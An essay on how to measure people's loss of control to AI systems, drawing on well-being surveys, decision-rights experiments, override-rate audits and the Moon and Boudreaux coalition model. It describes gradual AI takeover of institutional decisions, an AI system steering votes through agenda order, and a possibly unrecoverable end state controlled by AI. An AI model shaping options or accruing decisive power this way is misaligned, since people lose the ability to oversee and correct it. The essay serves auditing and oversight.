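One study asked people to consider patients who died at 70 after a month in intensive care. It asked how much earlier a patient could die and still have an equally good life overall if that last month were improved in one of four ways: less pain, more support for the family, more control over daily surroundings, or a say in treatment. For each one, the median answer was more than seven months. Feeling better for one month can hardly make up for losing seven months of life, so people seem to value these things for more than how they feel at the time.

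Adler (2013) argues in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* that well-being surveys are poor evidence of whether people have what they want, because people have preferences about things outside their own minds.

### Where freedom ranks

In 2012 the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones reported that people's hypothetical choices usually matched what they thought would make them happiest. When the two differed, a sense of control over one's life helped explain the choice.

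In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) then collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed on a few of these aspects. One option might offer slightly more happiness and the other slightly more freedom. Because the researchers varied the aspects at random, they could estimate how much weight people gave to each.

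Happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the largest weights, but freedom of choice had at least as much weight. When people voted on policies for the whole country, political rights also ranked high. The journal version (Benjamin et al., 2014) also lists freedom among the aspects with high weights. People may say they value freedom partly because it sounds admirable, and their choices had no real consequences for them.

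In a laboratory, researchers can make the choices cost money. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, gave one person in each pair the right to make a decision that affected what both earned. She could keep this right or hand it to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort she would require from her partner before handing it over. At that minimum, keeping the right and giving it up were equally attractive to her.

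Keeping the decision and giving it up each amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later, the researchers showed participants both gambles with no decision attached and asked how much money each was worth to them. Participants who cared only about the payoffs would have valued the two equally. Most put a higher value on the gamble that came from giving up the decision, by roughly 17% on average. At that average, someone whose gamble from keeping the decision was worth 100 francs would have given it up only for a gamble worth about 117 francs.

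Ferreira (2024), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reports that people in France and Japan also valued control for its own sake. The only significant motive was a desire for self-reliance, rather than for power or independence from others. People might therefore mind handing a decision to software as much as handing it to a boss. But people in these experiments knew when they were giving up a decision, so the results are weak evidence about losses nobody notices.

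### If nobody feels the loss

If well-being is only how life feels, the shop worker whose scheduling software ignores her preferences has lost nothing so far, because being ignored makes no difference to anything she experiences. Anyone who claims she is worse off has to explain how. On this view, telling her about it might be the only thing that harms her.

People who hold this view can also explain why others say they would give up so much for control. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, point out that people underestimate adaptation and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. A question about losing control makes people think about control, so their answers may reflect dread more than later suffering. Loewenstein and Ubel's exercise only partly answers this objection, because it dealt with people's tendency to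 underestimate adaptation but not their tendency to exaggerate the importance of what they are thinking about.

Courts face a similar question when they compensate injured people, and legal scholars disagree about it. Swedloff (2014) cites Cass Sunstein's warning that juries are likely to overestimate how much happiness an injury takes away, and Ubel and Loewenstein's argument that awards for pain and suffering shouldn't be only about pain and suffering.

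In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a critic argues that a group can lose relative power without its members becoming worse off. The aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution, but the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. The critic thinks humans could likewise live well beside more powerful AI systems by living off legally protected property, much as retired people live on their savings.

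The comparison fits Britain better than Russia, where nobles lost their estates after 1917 and, in many cases, their lives. A survey of Russian nobles in 1910 could have found them satisfied. Control over institutions is partly a kind of insurance, and people can lose insurance without feeling any different until they need it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 2% chance that a government adopts a policy that lowers everyone's life satisfaction by 2 points. If voters can get rid of it within a year, the expected loss in any year is about 0.04 points. If they have lost that power and the policy stays, the chance that they are living under it after 20 years is:

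$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The expected loss is then about 0.67 points. But two-thirds of the countries whose voters had lost their power would never have had such a policy, and their scores would be as high as before.

This reply is compatible with the view that well-being is how life feels, since the harm is still to how people feel, but comes later. People can still disagree about how likely that harm is, and about whether the law would keep protecting people who could no longer enforce it. So even someone who cares only about feelings has a reason to measure agency directly, unless they are confident that nobody will need that agency.

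### Asking people about control

The cheapest way to reveal such a loss is to add more questions about control to existing surveys. The OECD's longer module already includes a statement about being able to do what one values. Such questions can detect losses that people notice but no longer mind, or that other gains offset. For instance, British employees reported a large fall in their influence at work while their job satisfaction changed little.

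The main weakness of asking people how much control they have is that they can be wrong, or judge it by what they are used to. Asking about events should help. A survey could ask whether people had tried in the past year to change a decision an organisation made about them, and what happened. Few people will have tried, though, so the survey would need a large sample.

The question about whether life is worthwhile is less useful for detecting lost agency. A nurse may find her work as worthwhile as ever after software starts planning it, because her patients still recover. Scores could even rise if AI took over the dull parts of people's jobs.

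### Giving freedom a weight

Benjamin and colleagues propose combining many survey answers into one index. Each aspect of well-being, *w*, counts in proportion to how much people say they value a little more of it:

$$\Delta u \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial u}{\partial w_k} \, \Delta w_k$$

Here Δ*u* is the change in a person's well-being and the fraction is the weight for aspect *k*. Suppose life satisfaction and freedom of choice each have a weight of 1. If a man's satisfaction stays at 70 out of 100 but his rating of his freedom drops from 60 to 50, the index falls by 10 points.

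The index would register a loss that people notice and think important, even if they are as satisfied as before. It would still miss a loss they don't notice, because people rate their own freedom. It could also count the same loss twice, since having less freedom may already have made them less satisfied.

The index's weights could adapt too. If researchers estimated them again after 20 years of declining control, people might have come to care less about freedom, and the index would then show a smaller loss. Statisticians handle a similar problem in measuring consumption by valuing goods at the prices of a fixed base year. Researchers could likewise keep the original weights and publish the index with both old and new weights. But people's values can also change for good reasons, and the first generation has no obvious right to set the weights for the next.

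### Testing whether people can still change or refuse something

Only a test can settle whether a crossing button works. An inspector could press it at 50 of 100 red lights, chosen at random, and compare the waits with and without a press. The shop worker could test the scheduling software by entering random preferences for a few months and checking whether her shifts followed them. Neither test depends on what anyone feels or believes, so both could reveal a loss that nobody had noticed.

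Inspectors could test larger institutions in much the same way. They could file an appeal that ought to succeed, or ask for a person instead of a chatbot and record how long it takes to reach one. They should also check what happens to people who refuse. If a patient may refuse an automated assessment but must then wait six months for a doctor, few people are really free to refuse.

Staff may learn to recognise a test and treat it with unusual care, so inspectors have to disguise it. Tests are also much better at showing whether one person has control than whether a population does. Nobody can rerun a national election with different votes to see whether policy changes.

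### Recording who decides

Institutions could also record who makes their decisions. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from the non-profit American research institute RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendation, how long they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the system handles. Boudreaux thinks that losing agency might feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier. If so, people could report more satisfaction as they lost control.

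Records can show a gradual change even if every step was sensible. But a signature on a form doesn't show that a person made the decision, as The Washington Stand, a conservative American news site, points out in its account of RAND's research. Low override rates are also ambiguous, because the staff may have stopped checking or the system may rarely be wrong. If staff override only wrong recommendations, then:

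$$\text{override rate} = \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors caught}$$

If an office's system is wrong 5% of the time and staff catch 80% of the errors, the override rate is 4%. The rate is also 4% if the system is wrong 20% of the time and staff catch only 20% of the errors. An inspector can tell these two offices apart by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the staff catch. Airports test security screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

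### Counting coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a more general way to describe who decides, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if the whole group adopts an option whenever everyone in the coalition prefers it. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

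Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten possible coalitions of this kind. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems replace people.

| People | AI systems | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
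|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four of the five seats. After the third, people need the support of at least one AI system to carry any decision, while the three AI systems together can carry one without any human support.

People can lose influence when AI systems gain decision-making power, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. They can also lose it through disenfranchisement, when fewer of them take part, or through agenda control, when an AI system shapes which options reach them.

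Agenda control is the hardest to see from a list of voters. Suppose three people vote on plans A, B and C. Ann ranks them A, B, C, Ben B, C, A, and Cara C, A, B. An AI system has no vote but chooses which two plans they compare first, and the winner then faces the third. Starting with A and B makes C the final winner, because A beats B and then loses to C. Starting with B and C makes A the final winner, because B beats C and then loses to A. Starting with A and C makes B the final winner. The system can therefore produce any of the three results, although every vote is human and every minimal coalition consists of people. An audit would have to record who chose the options and their order as well as who voted.

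In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit this description, so who is in the coalition matters as much as how many members it has. Boudreaux says people might be unable to recover from an end state controlled by AI systems, because the systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly.

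Moon and Boudreaux want institutions to check regularly whether they could restore human decision-making, and to keep the staff and knowledge needed to do so. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. RAND is developing "agency audits" to estimate how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

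The model describes committees precisely, but most institutions don't decide by formal votes. Someone has to judge whether a manager who approves every recommendation belongs to the decisive coalition, and the metrics are only as accurate as that judgement. Identifying the decisive coalitions for a country's culture would be even harder. The model is most useful for a single institution, and even there it needs tests of what people can actually do.

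### A benefits office that adopts AI

In a hypothetical office that decides 10,000 housing benefit claims a month, an AI system recommends an award and a caseworker approves or changes it. The elected council sets the rules. The figures below are invented, but a real office could collect the same data.

| Indicator | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' satisfaction with the service (0–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 |
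| Claimants who think they could get a wrong decision changed | 58% | 61% |
| Kinds of decision on which the system makes recommendations | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Median time a caseworker spends on a claim | 11 minutes | 90 seconds |
| Recommendations that caseworkers override | 6% | 2% |
| Planted errors that caseworkers catch | 70% | 25% |
| Test appeals that a person reads and decides within 30 days | 90% | 40% |
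| Old claims that caseworkers decide correctly without the system | 88% | 61% |
| Proposed rule changes that staff drafted without AI | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The first two rows would reassure the council, since they show that claimants get faster decisions and feel slightly more able to challenge them. The next three rows are ambiguous, because caseworkers using a better system would also spend less time on each claim and override fewer recommendations.

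The planted errors help explain why the override rate fell. If they are about as easy to catch as real ones, dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors caught gives the system's error rate. That was about 8.6% in the first year (6% divided by 70%) and 8% in the third (2% divided by 25%). The system has barely improved, and overrides fell because caseworkers catch far fewer mistakes. Wrong awards that nobody corrects have risen from about 260 a month to 600. If caseworkers had still caught 70% of planted errors in the third year, an override rate of 2% would have implied an error rate of only about 3%, and the fall in overrides would have reflected a real improvement in the system.

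The test appeals show that claimants have lost some ability to change a decision, although they believe the opposite. The old claims show whether the office could go back to deciding for itself. The cases used are closed, so nobody loses a payment because of the test. The last row is a rough check on agenda control, since councillors may vote freely but see only proposals that the system helped to write.

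Any of these indicators could be gamed on its own. To raise the override rate, a manager could tell caseworkers to change a few awards at random. To increase the time spent on each claim, a manager could make them wait before clicking. An outside auditor should therefore plant the errors and file the test appeals, and the council should decide in advance what happens if the results are poor. For example, if caseworkers caught fewer than half of the planted errors, they could go back to deciding a random tenth of claims before seeing the recommendation. That would keep their skills in use and show how often they disagree with the system when it hasn't influenced them. In his own work, Boudreaux similarly writes down his ideas before he asks an AI model for its answer.
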